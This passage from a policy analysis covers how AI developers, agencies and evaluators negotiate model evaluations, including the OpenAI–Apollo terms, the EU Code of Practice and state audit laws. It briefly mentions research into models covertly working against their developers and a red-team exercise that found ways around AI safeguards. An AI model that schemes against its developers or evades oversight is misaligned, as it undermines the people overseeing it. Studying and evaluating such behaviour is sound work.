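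The companies' position looked different in private. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that embedded evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Another person with knowledge of past dealings said that information a lab regards as a trade secret can also be what readers need to judge a model's risk.

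Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had already worked with control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information, not approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. By 8 October, one source said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. The news reports rely partly on unnamed people describing unfinished negotiations, so they are better evidence of what the parties argued about than of what they finally accepted. Anthropic's own statement is firmer evidence, and the right it reserved to approve new evaluators' reports is hard to reconcile with publication "without editorial control".

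Relations at OpenAI worsened that month when the company dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, the case shows why the letter called for candid conversations with staff, since employees who fear for their jobs will tell an embedded evaluator less.

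### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes many of the terms. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, whether models have tried to do so, and whether anyone would notice. The next table compares Apollo's terms with the open letter.

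| What the letter asks | What OpenAI and Apollo agreed | Does it meet the request? |
|---|---|---|
| Several evaluators with different expertise | Four organisations, each with its own focus | Largely |
| The access of a highly privileged employee | Some of the resources that researchers use, depending on what the assessment needs | No |
| Publication of findings and evidence, with narrow and temporary redactions | Two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Partly |
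| Candid talks with staff | Apollo can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Partly |

The redaction clause is a substantive agreement. OpenAI can no longer ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it looks bad, and Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers would know that information is missing but not what it is.

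thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord, a voluntary text that technology executives signed with President Trump in late September, and did not mention the earlier promise. The accord asks only for work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, which is much easier to satisfy. Two reports in four months would meet GovAI's quarterly minimum while the project lasts, but a four-month project isn't a continuous assessment.

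Four months is still far longer than the four business days OpenAI gave SecureBio for Astra that same year. One likely reason is that SecureBio was testing a product OpenAI was about to sell, whereas Apollo is studying training and internal use, which need not hold up a release. Companies seem more willing to give evaluators deep access than to delay a release for them. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models. In *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR describes a four-week assessment that included the models' raw reasoning, and states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

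These agreements are only partial evidence against the sceptics, who doubt that developers will consent to burdensome terms. OpenAI accepted outside scrutiny that it could have refused, but it agreed the terms with each evaluator separately, after public criticism. No forum text requires it or any other developer to offer those terms again.

### What agencies and evaluators want for themselves

Public agencies also have interests beyond accurate testing. When the International Network published its areas of consensus, NIST announced that CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network and for approaches that reflect rigorous measurement science. It also listed American values, innovation and resistance to authoritarian influence among the aims of taking part. These aims don't always coincide with good measurement. For example, a rule giving every member institute the same access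 as CAISI would make results easier to check abroad but might expose American companies' secrets to foreign governments.

Agencies can have reasons to hide findings too. In October 2024, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems during a two-day exercise organised by NIST and the evaluation company Humane Intelligence. NIST never published the report on the exercise. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* cites people familiar with the matter who claim that officials withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment, so this motive remains an allegation. Whatever the reason, a standard that required evaluators to publish unfavourable results would have constrained the agency in this case, as well as the companies.

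UK AISI, by contrast, says that third-party evaluators play a crucial role in promoting "trusted adoption of AI", which makes their work part of an economic goal as well as a safety one. It does not seek to mandate requirements. An institute without legal powers relies on developers for access to unreleased models, and a developer that dislikes its demands can offer less next time. It may therefore avoid some disputes and settle for a procedural text if a stricter one would endanger its access.

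Evaluators also have a market to protect. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Some of the work is now commercial. A consortium led by FAR.AI, with SecureBio, SaferAI and GovAI among its members, won a European Commission contract to monitor how AI might widen access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The heads of FAR.AI and SaferAI and one of SecureBio's managers signed the open letter.

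The letter's conditions suit such organisations. A ban on other significant business with AI companies would keep out large consultancies, which have many clients, and favour small specialists. The ban could still be justified, because the same conflict of interest would worry a reader with no commercial stake. But agencies should ask whether each condition protects the reader of a report or only the evaluator's share of the work. A minimum number of embedded organisations, for instance, may do both.

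Personal ties are harder to regulate. METR has disclosed that it works in a research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some of its people have close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety specialist, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers. A rule against any past connection would leave few qualified evaluators, so disclosure and recusal are more practical for now.

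### Do commercial stakes slow consensus?

The economist Timothy Simcoe tested this in a 2012 *American Economic Review* study of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The IETF's volunteers write many of the technical rules computers use to exchange data, and they decide by rough consensus. The IETF publicly archives its drafts and discussions, so Simcoe could measure how long proposals took to get from first draft to final version. The process slowed down between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became a large business.

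Simcoe measured commercial stakes by the share of private-sector participants in a working group, which he estimated from e-mail addresses. A link between that share and delay might only mean that companies join the groups with the hardest problems, so he compared proposed standards with IETF documents that merely give information or describe experiments. These documents come out of a similar process but don't commit anybody to a common design. A larger private-sector share went with longer delays for standards, but not for the other documents. He therefore linked the slowdown to conflicts over who would gain from the chosen design.

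The comparison is convincing evidence that stakes matter, although it can't exclude every alternative. For example, companies might have joined groups whose standards were unusually complicated but whose informational papers weren't. The study also measures only delay, so it doesn't show whether conflict makes texts vaguer. An internet standard has to be precise enough for two manufacturers' equipment to work together, so a committee in conflict could take longer but couldn't easily leave out the disputed part. But if members of a forum on AI evaluation disagree about how long access should last and want a text by the next summit, they can write "sufficient time" and finish on schedule. Conflict of the kind Simcoe studied may therefore produce faster and vaguer texts in AI than it did at the IETF.

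His result also helps separate this explanation from a purely scientific one. If ignorance were the main obstacle, AI forums should find it about as hard to agree on methods as on money. They should settle questions of method, such as how to split test items for tuning, much sooner than questions about access or publication if the main obstacle is what the parties have at stake. The Network's July document fits this second pattern, and the splits in the Evals Consensus survey partly fit it too.

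### The companies' reply

Companies have a serious case for keeping some control over evaluations. Their staff know the models best, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that few outside organisations can run rigorous and secure assessments. An outsider may misread a strange result that a company engineer could quickly explain. This gives some support to Anthropic's cautious approach to new evaluators, or at least to giving companies a right to comment. Brundage and colleagues likewise want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors.

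The security argument is also strong. Each additional person with deep access increases the risk of a leak, and the company would bear much of the blame for one. The public would suffer too if a thief obtained the weights of a model that could help with cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants assessors to prove that they can protect sensitive information before they receive it.

Other industries protect secrets without giving the company control of the verdict. Brundage and colleagues note that businesses routinely show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security specialists they hire to attack their systems. A developer could show its most sensitive material to a few of the evaluators, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The evaluators could then give the full report to the board, and in some cases to a regulator, and publish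 a version without the secrets. A developer's expertise justifies letting it correct mistakes, and security justifies redactions, but neither justifies letting it approve the conclusions. Nor do they justify limiting a test to four days, since a short test can leak as much as a long one.

Finally, companies argue that they want credible tests anyway, because customers and investors will trust a model more after an independent check. This can be true, especially for a developer whose model is safer than its rivals'. Such a developer would invite strict evaluators, the next safest would follow to avoid being mistaken for the worst, and customers would eventually take a refusal as a warning. But this works only if customers can tell a strict test from a lenient one. When contracts are secret, a four-day test whose report the developer had to approve can get the same line in a press release as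 a four-month investigation. Apollo's decision to publish its terms with OpenAI lets readers judge how strict they are, and a company that expects to do well under strict terms has good reason to want its competitors' contracts published too.

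## Whether legal force changes what is agreed

OpenAI can refuse to renew the terms it gave Apollo because no law requires it to offer them. A law could remove that choice, and it could also affect what companies accept while they are still negotiating a standard. People disagree about whether legal force makes a standard firmer or looser. We can now compare texts from the EU, several American states and the White House that differ widely in legal force.

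### The threat of an imposed rule

Political scientists say that parties negotiate in the "shadow of hierarchy" when a government can impose its own rule if the talks fail. Fritz Scharpf, a political scientist, made the phrase well known in the 1990s. In the earlier example of five parties, one company would guarantee evaluators no more than 5 days and in practice gave them 2. Suppose it now thinks that if the talks fail, a regulator is equally likely to impose 30 days or to change nothing. It then expects to give 16 days on average if it refuses a deal (0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 2), so it has a reason to accept a guarantee of 15. If it puts the chance of an imposed rule at only 10%, it expects to give 4.8 days, which is less than it would have guaranteed anyway, so the threat doesn't raise what it will guarantee.

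The counter-argument is that legal force gives a company more reason to resist specific terms, because breaking them after signing becomes more expensive. Suppose a company expects to miss a 20-day guarantee in one release out of ten. If the text is voluntary and each miss costs $5 million in bad publicity, the guarantee costs an average of $500,000 per release. If a regulator can fine the company $600 million for each miss, the average rises to $60 million, and the company has a much stronger reason to pay lawyers to get "20 days" replaced with "sufficient time". A fine of that size is realistic under the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for developers of general-purpose models, or $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

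When a government can both impose rules and punish broken promises, companies have a reason to sign an agreement but also to keep its terms loose. Which effect is stronger may depend on who writes the text.

### How the EU wrote its Code

The AI Act creates both pressures. It requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate those models but leaves the details to a code of practice. If no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could have imposed common rules. Companies choose whether to sign the code. According to *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), signatories can use the code to demonstrate that they comply with the Act, but following it is not conclusive evidence that they do.

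Drafting began on 30 September 2024 with a plenary of nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They divided into four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on severe risks. Independent experts appointed by the EU's AI Office, rather than the participants, chaired the groups and wrote the drafts, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). Nine of these experts wrote the safety and security chapter, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. Two others, Marta Ziosi and Anka Reuel, have also published research on AI standards and evaluations, so that work is not an outsider's view of the Code.

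The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published on 14 November, drew on nearly 430 submissions from industry, academia and civil society. The Commission's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) gave participants two weeks, until 28 November, to rate and comment on each measure. A volunteer who also has a job needs longer than that, although a company with a policy department does not.

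Developers also had their own meetings, including a workshop on 23 October 2024, before the first draft appeared. After the third draft, according to the European Commission's *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, the organisers offered dedicated workshops to developers and to representatives of EU member states, and the chairs planned others for civil society and companies that build on the models. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two campaign groups, complained in 2025 that developers had privileged access. Consulting the companies that must carry out a rule is reasonable, but a developer in a small workshop has a much better chance of changing the wording than one of 1,000 people in a plenary.

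Still, no participant in the EU process could block the text. A company that disliked a clause could lobby the drafters or refuse to sign, but the drafters could keep the clause either way. In the NTIA's talks on facial recognition, by contrast, the industry could prevent a rule by withholding its consent.

### Outside evaluation from first draft to final text

The duty to use independent external evaluators is a good test of the drafting, because companies openly opposed it.

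| Version | What it asked of companies | Main qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | "Sufficient independent expert testing" before release | Assessment "as appropriate", especially for severe risks |
| Second draft, that winter | Send outside assessors' reports to the AI Office and explain how they affected the decision to release | Companies could follow a responsible disclosure policy |
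| Third draft, March 2025 | Outside assessment before and after release | Industry asked for it to be optional |
| Final text, July 2025 | Evaluations by qualified outsiders for each systemic risk | Two exceptions |

In the first draft, the European Commission's appointed experts did not define an appropriate evaluator but asked participants to suggest a definition and to say when outside assessment might be unnecessary or even counterproductive. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) added the reporting duties. By the third draft, techUK (2025), a British technology trade association, told its members that developers would need to have these models evaluated by independent external experts.

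Industry bodies objected to the external risk assessments, which some called burdensome, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*. A position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, argued that the AI Act lets developers choose between internal and external testing, and that few qualified assessors exist. It proposed that the Code merely encourage outside assessment, and only when the model posed more risk than existing ones and the developer lacked the expertise to assess it but could find a qualified assessor.

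The drafters kept the duty to use outside evaluators, with two exceptions. Under Appendix 3.5, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, a company is exempt only if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model, or if it fails to find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. These exceptions resemble two of the position paper's three conditions, though the drafters may have had other reasons for including them. They did not accept the remaining condition, so having its own experts does not exempt a company from outside evaluation.

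The exception for similar models applies only if the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially increase the risk. That helps a company catching up with its rivals but rarely one releasing the most capable model so far. However, any model already on the market when the Code appeared can serve as a reference if the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable, even if nobody outside its developer has ever tested it.

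The final duty is also narrower in some respects than the one in the first draft. That draft mentioned the AI Office as a possible tester before release, and suggested that outsiders might review the company's safety policy and whether its safeguards were adequate. Appendix 3.5 requires only model evaluations. In exchange, companies lost the freedom that the words "as appropriate" had given them.

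Other clauses support the counter-argument. The second draft proposed numerical targets, for example that 80% of the evaluations a company used for its highest risk tier should be state of the art. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had none, and said participants should not expect them in the final version either, because the drafters had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. The sceptics would have predicted this. But a company could easily have met the 80% target without improving its evaluations. If four of its six evaluations were state of the art, it would have scored 67%, and could have reached 80% by dropping one of the weaker two and learning less about its model.

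The first draft included a clause requiring companies to send the AI Office the same safety report that they used for their own decisions. Some respondents warned that legal departments might then insist on approving research into severe risks before staff could begin it. The drafters removed the clause and asked companies to explain their reasoning instead. The warning may have been self-serving, but the problem is real, because employees may be less candid in internal memos if they know a regulator will read them.

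### What Appendix 3 requires

Appendix 3 covers how companies must evaluate their models, and it starts from ideas that researchers had recently proposed. In November 2024 Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, wrote that no standards yet existed to promote the quality of such evaluations. They proposed four aims:

- internal validity: the result reflects what the model did, not a flaw in the test
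- external validity: the result says something about behaviour outside the test
- reproducibility: someone who repeats the test with the same data and methods gets a consistent result
- portability: different organisations can easily run the same test on their own equipment

The second draft of the Code included all four, with a very similar definition of internal validity. Appendix 3.1 of the final text requires the first three but leaves out portability. Leaving out portability makes it harder to compare companies. If two evaluators can run each other's tests, they can find out whether the model or the method explains the difference in their scores.

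The Code's rules on elicitation are stricter than anything in the International Network's guidance. A company that signs the Code must use state-of-the-art techniques and at least match the efforts of people who might misuse the model. Under the Network's text, evaluator X in the earlier example could defend its score of 34% as a measure of ordinary use. A signatory could not use that score to show that the risk of cyberattacks was acceptable, because a determined attacker would try harder. Evaluator Y's approach is much closer to what the Code requires.

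Even under the Code, two companies' results might not be comparable, because each company writes the scenarios that determine which attackers its tests should represent. One company might assume a lone amateur who makes ten attempts and another a criminal group that makes a thousand, and both could defend their choice as appropriate. The AI Office could object, which nobody in the Network has the authority to do.

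Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams need technical skill, knowledge of the risk in question, adequate computing budgets and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods. This comes close to the guarantee of more testing time that would prove the sceptics wrong, and OpenAI signed the Code. But a company can argue that its case is unusual, so the example is weaker than a guarantee.

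| Provision | Does it rule anything out? | Would results be comparable? | Does it say what result requires action? | Could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the efforts of likely attackers | Yes, relying on weak elicitation in tests for misuse | More than under the Network's text, but companies choose the attackers | No | The AI Office can |
| Allow enough time, such as 20 business days | Probably, very short tests of new risks | No | No | Yes, if the evaluator discloses its time |
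| Use outside evaluators, with two exceptions | Yes, relying on internal tests alone | No | No | The AI Office can |
| Define measurable risk tiers | Yes, having no tiers | No, each company defines its own | No | The AI Office can |
| Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | Yes, releasing a model despite an unacceptable finding | No | It fixes the consequence but not the score | The AI Office can |
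| Let outside evaluators publish what they find after release | Yes, blocking publication for more than 30 business days, except in rare cases | No | No | Yes |

The publication rule is one of the most demanding in the Code. After release, companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. They must not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing confidential user data.

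The Code requires each company to define its own measurable risk tiers, based on capabilities, instead of setting a common threshold. At least one tier must be beyond what the company's model has reached, and the company must add a safety margin for problems such as poor elicitation. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again. A company that sets a high tier can therefore release a model that a more cautious company would hold back.

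The Code is much more substantive than the Network's texts by the four-question test. We can't attribute the whole difference to legal force, though, because independent drafters wrote the Code and didn't need the companies to agree to each sentence. A voluntary forum could also appoint such drafters, but it would have more trouble persuading companies to sign the result.

### Who signed and who refused

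The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. No large Chinese developer was on the list. Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act.

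A company gains less by refusing to sign the Code than by leaving a voluntary forum. When the Digital Advertising Alliance left the Do Not Track group, its members had no duty to follow any version of the rules. Meta must still comply with the AI Act and show in some other way that it does. The Commission has also warned that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information. Most of the leading Western developers signed a detailed text, which supports the shadow-of-hierarchy argument, although Meta's complaint about uncertainty is evidence against it.

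Civil society groups had different objections. Reporters Without Borders left the process in early 2025 because it thought the drafts neglected the public's access to reliable information. Others objected to the treatment of fundamental rights. Under the first draft, companies would have had to treat large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, but the final list of risks that every signatory must assess has only four entries: biological, nuclear and similar weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Responding to the third draft, Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said the Code should properly reflect the interests of people who use AI products or are subject to them.

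The drafters replied that they had faced difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. The Act defines systemic risks as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. An old, weak model can reject job applicants because of their sex, so discrimination fits that definition badly. The final text still requires companies to consider discrimination when they look for further risks, but lets them decide whether it qualifies. The drafters did refuse industry on another point, keeping harmful manipulation on the compulsory list after the position paper had asked them to remove it.

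The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Paskov and colleagues list powers to demand information, request safety measures, remove a model from the market and impose fines. These powers are only a few months old, so it is too early to tell how strictly the Commission will interpret words such as "adequate" and "state of the art".

The drafters worried about whether the AI Office would have enough staff. In a statement published with the final text, they said they wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also warned that the Act's threshold for computing power could soon cover hundreds of models, whereas they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. If developers think the office is too busy to check their evaluations, they are in a similar position to the company that put the chance of an imposed rule at 10%.

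### The formal standards committee

The AI Act was supposed to rely mainly on formal standards. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the Act is product safety legislation, in which European standards bodies write the detailed rules and companies use them to show compliance. For AI, the body responsible is JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC whose experts are sent by national standards bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that more than half of the committee members it had identified worked for companies or consultancies.

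The committee missed the Commission's deadline of the end of April 2025 for the standards. That October, CEN and CENELEC decided to let small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts, and to let a standard skip its final vote if it passed an earlier one. They hoped to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. These measures save time partly by shortening the search for consensus, and that search is the main reason for using a formal body.

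Even if the committee had met its deadline, it would have settled little about frontier models. The Commission's request concerned high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and covered topics such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The Commission did not ask for a way to test whether a general-purpose model can help with weapons or cyberattacks. The Code's drafters expected that companies might one day use international standards for some of its duties. Until suitable standards exist, the Code is the most detailed official guide to what the Act requires of frontier evaluations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models.

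The Code took nine months to write, while the committee missed a two-year deadline. The comparison is unfair to the committee, which had more subjects to cover and had to reconcile the national bodies' positions. But it suggests that when a law needs detailed rules quickly, appointed drafters have an advantage over a committee that must reach consensus.

### What American states require

American states, by contrast, mostly regulate the people who check AI models rather than how the models are tested. Several use the idea of an independent verification organisation, an expert body that a state licenses or designates to assess AI systems. Kalkar and colleagues summarise the laws passed in 2026.

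| Law | Whom it covers | What it requires | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Organisations that want state designation as verifiers | Evidence of expertise, independence and documented evaluation methods | Designation by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Registration with the state | By 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yearly independent audits concerning catastrophic risk | From 2028 |
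| Connecticut HB 5222 | Up to five approved verifiers, and companies that choose to use them | Assessment against risk standards that the state sets | Pilot, passed in May 2026 |

Only Illinois requires developers to undergo an outside audit, and the auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers. California's SB 813 lets an organisation become an official verifier but doesn't require developers to hire one. Connecticut encourages outside checks by letting a company that passes one use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case.

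Many of these laws and bills acknowledge that there are no settled standards for assessing AI or its assessors. Legislators have instead drawn on existing federal, state and international guidance and on academic work. This is sensible in a field that changes every few months, because a detail written into statute, such as the number of attempts an evaluation requires, might take years to change. It also means that voluntary guidance may become part of the law without its writers knowing.

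The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would have licensed verifiers assess the largest developers every six months and require CAISI to develop evaluation standards. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would allow the government to act if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a catastrophe that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. This threshold is unusually precise for a company's proposal, but it specifies a level of harm rather than a test result. Evaluators would still have to work out whether a model that solves 61% of cyberattack tasks could cause damage on that scale.

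### How guidance gains legal effect

Suppose an Illinois auditor has to judge whether a developer tested its model properly, and turns to the International Network's guidance because the law gives no detailed method. The guidance recommends multiple trials per item, but only as good practice. A developer that ran each item once might fail its audit, while one that ran each item twice would probably pass. Running multiple trials would in effect become compulsory, but the developer would still choose how many to run.

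Roberts and Ziosi describe a more direct version, in which a law cites a standard by name, making it legally binding. They also note that world trade rules encourage countries to base technical regulations on international standards. A loosely worded international standard could therefore become the basis for loosely worded laws in many countries.

A law's effect depends heavily on whether it refers to one edition of a standard or to whichever edition is current. A law that fixes the 2026 edition may require developers to follow outdated methods in 2029. If the law instead refers to the current edition, forum members can change companies' legal duties without a parliamentary vote. Companies then have a strong reason to send lawyers as well as engineers to drafting meetings, and the lawyers will probably prefer vague words such as "appropriate" to specific numbers such as "ten".

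Legal force can also make vague wording more precise over time, which is hard for voluntary forums. If the AI Office told one company that two attempts per task were not state of the art, others would learn what the phrase requires. An American court could do something similar by ruling on whether an auditor had been competent. Supporters of legal backing can therefore accept a loose text now and expect regulators and courts to tighten it case by case. But a regulator with few staff might accept two attempts because it has no time to argue, and that decision could become the precedent.

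### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 lacks all of these mechanisms. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump. According to NPR, the document signalled that there would be no government regulation for now. The companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator on their safety practices.

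The EU Code also calls for outside evaluators, but it describes their qualifications, the access and time they need, and when a company may do without them. A company could meet the accord's pledge by hiring one auditor for a week to read its safety policy.

Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) offer a rough comparison. Meta rejected the whole EU Code, including its detailed rules on evaluation, but signed the accord 14 months later. xAI accepted both the accord and the Code's safety chapter. Meta's choice is what we would expect if the counter-argument were right, because Meta signed the short text that carries no fines and refused the detailed one that helps a regulator judge compliance. But Meta may instead have changed its mind about outside evaluators after a year of AI security incidents, or found it harder to refuse a president than the European Commission. xAI's decision shows that at least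 one company unenthusiastic about the rest of the Code was willing to accept its evaluation rules when the law would apply to it anyway.

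## Whether signatories do what they agreed

The White House accord will be better judged by whether the companies that signed it hire outside evaluators, and on what terms, than by its wording, because signatories can ignore a precise text or read a vague one strictly. For example, "sufficient time" would be a real concession if every signatory responded by giving evaluators 20 days.

A company may comply with an agreement by doing what it would have done anyway. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that governments keep most of their treaties partly because many treaties require little that governments weren't already going to do.

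| Clause | Would do it without the agreement | Do it after signing | Compliance | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish benchmark scores | 9 | 10 | 100% | 1 more developer |
| Wait for outside tests before release | 1 | 4 | 40% | 3 more developers |

Fewer companies complied with the second clause, but it changed what more of them did. Showing this requires knowing how many would have complied without the agreement, which nobody can observe once all ten have signed. Researchers can estimate that number from the companies' earlier behavior or from similar companies that didn't sign. Both methods are imperfect because companies tend to sign what they already plan to do. Very low compliance is easier to interpret, since an agreement can't have changed much for signatories that never followed it.

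### The 2023 White House commitments

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them from what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The grades are now dated, but no later study covers these commitments in as much detail.

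The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

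The top score overstates compliance, because half the companies made no audio or images and so met most of that commitment automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%. The bottom score, for security, depends on Palantir, which gets full marks in the paper's detailed results but none in its text. Without those marks, the average falls to 17%.

The results for evaluation are uneven. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps market the models. Seven showed that they had red-teamed their models internally and eight that outsiders had done so, but only five reported safety evaluations. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that their red-teaming covered every area on the White House's list, which included weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and bias. They were also the only companies credited with sharing non-public information with the government, through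 their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke a commitment, because seven of the eight commitments contained nothing about publishing evidence, and a company might have good reasons to keep its security measures private. Points don't prove that the commitments had any effect either, because Wang and colleagues searched for what companies had done since the beginning of 2023, and the first seven companies didn't sign until July. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other companies 41%. Membership may have helped, or companies with large safety teams may have been more likely both to join and to score well.

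### The Seoul commitments

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 made a stronger promise. According to AGORA's copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each also agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds.

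Publication is the easiest part to check. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported just after the deadline that most of the 16 original signatories had not fully kept the promise. That November, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published a framework. Stelling and colleagues name only six that had not. The difference is IBM and Samsung Electronics, which both signed in 2024 but are neither among those six nor among the twelve companies whose frameworks the researchers graded.

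The most recent assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, one of which concerns the Seoul commitments. The index recommends that Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) publish full safety frameworks, about 16 months after the deadline both had accepted. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. The grades reflect the reviewers' view of good practice and aren't rates of compliance with the commitments.

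Companies can also change a framework after publishing it. xAI's draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published that August, did not. xAI had released Grok 4 in July. Stelling and colleagues, citing the tracker AI Lab Watch, note that the model's results on cyber evaluations exceeded the draft's thresholds. They also report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results.

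Google DeepMind's revision was less dramatic. The second version of its framework described a dangerous level of AI-driven research as one that substantially accelerated progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The third version kept "substantially" but dropped the example. It also allowed the company to justify releasing a model by comparing its added risk with that of competitors' models.

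A study that compares a company's conduct only with the latest text of its commitments may find full compliance even if the company has just weakened or deleted a threshold. The change may be innocent, since the company may have learned that its first threshold was badly chosen, or may have kept a stricter rule internally. Outsiders can't tell whether either is true unless the company explains the change.

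California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The law makes precise promises more credible but also riskier to publish, which gives companies a further reason to be careful about wording.

### Scores without the settings

The Seoul signatories also promised to report their models' capabilities and limitations. They can keep that promise by publishing only scores, but nobody can repeat a test without more detail. *Evaluation Cards* measures how often published results include enough detail to repeat the test. It combines leaderboards, evaluation logs and other public records into a database of 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

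The researchers required only a few details for a result to count as reproducible. An ordinary benchmark result had to include the temperature (a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary) and the maximum answer length. An agent test result also had to include the software, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. The researchers grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% of these lacked at least one required detail. Some of the remaining 1,760 or so may still be impossible to repeat exactly, because the researchers didn't require the random seed or the hardware. None of the agent results included the evaluation plan or the limits.

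In 180 cases where developers and outsiders had both reported a score for the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings. The outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average, which is also low.

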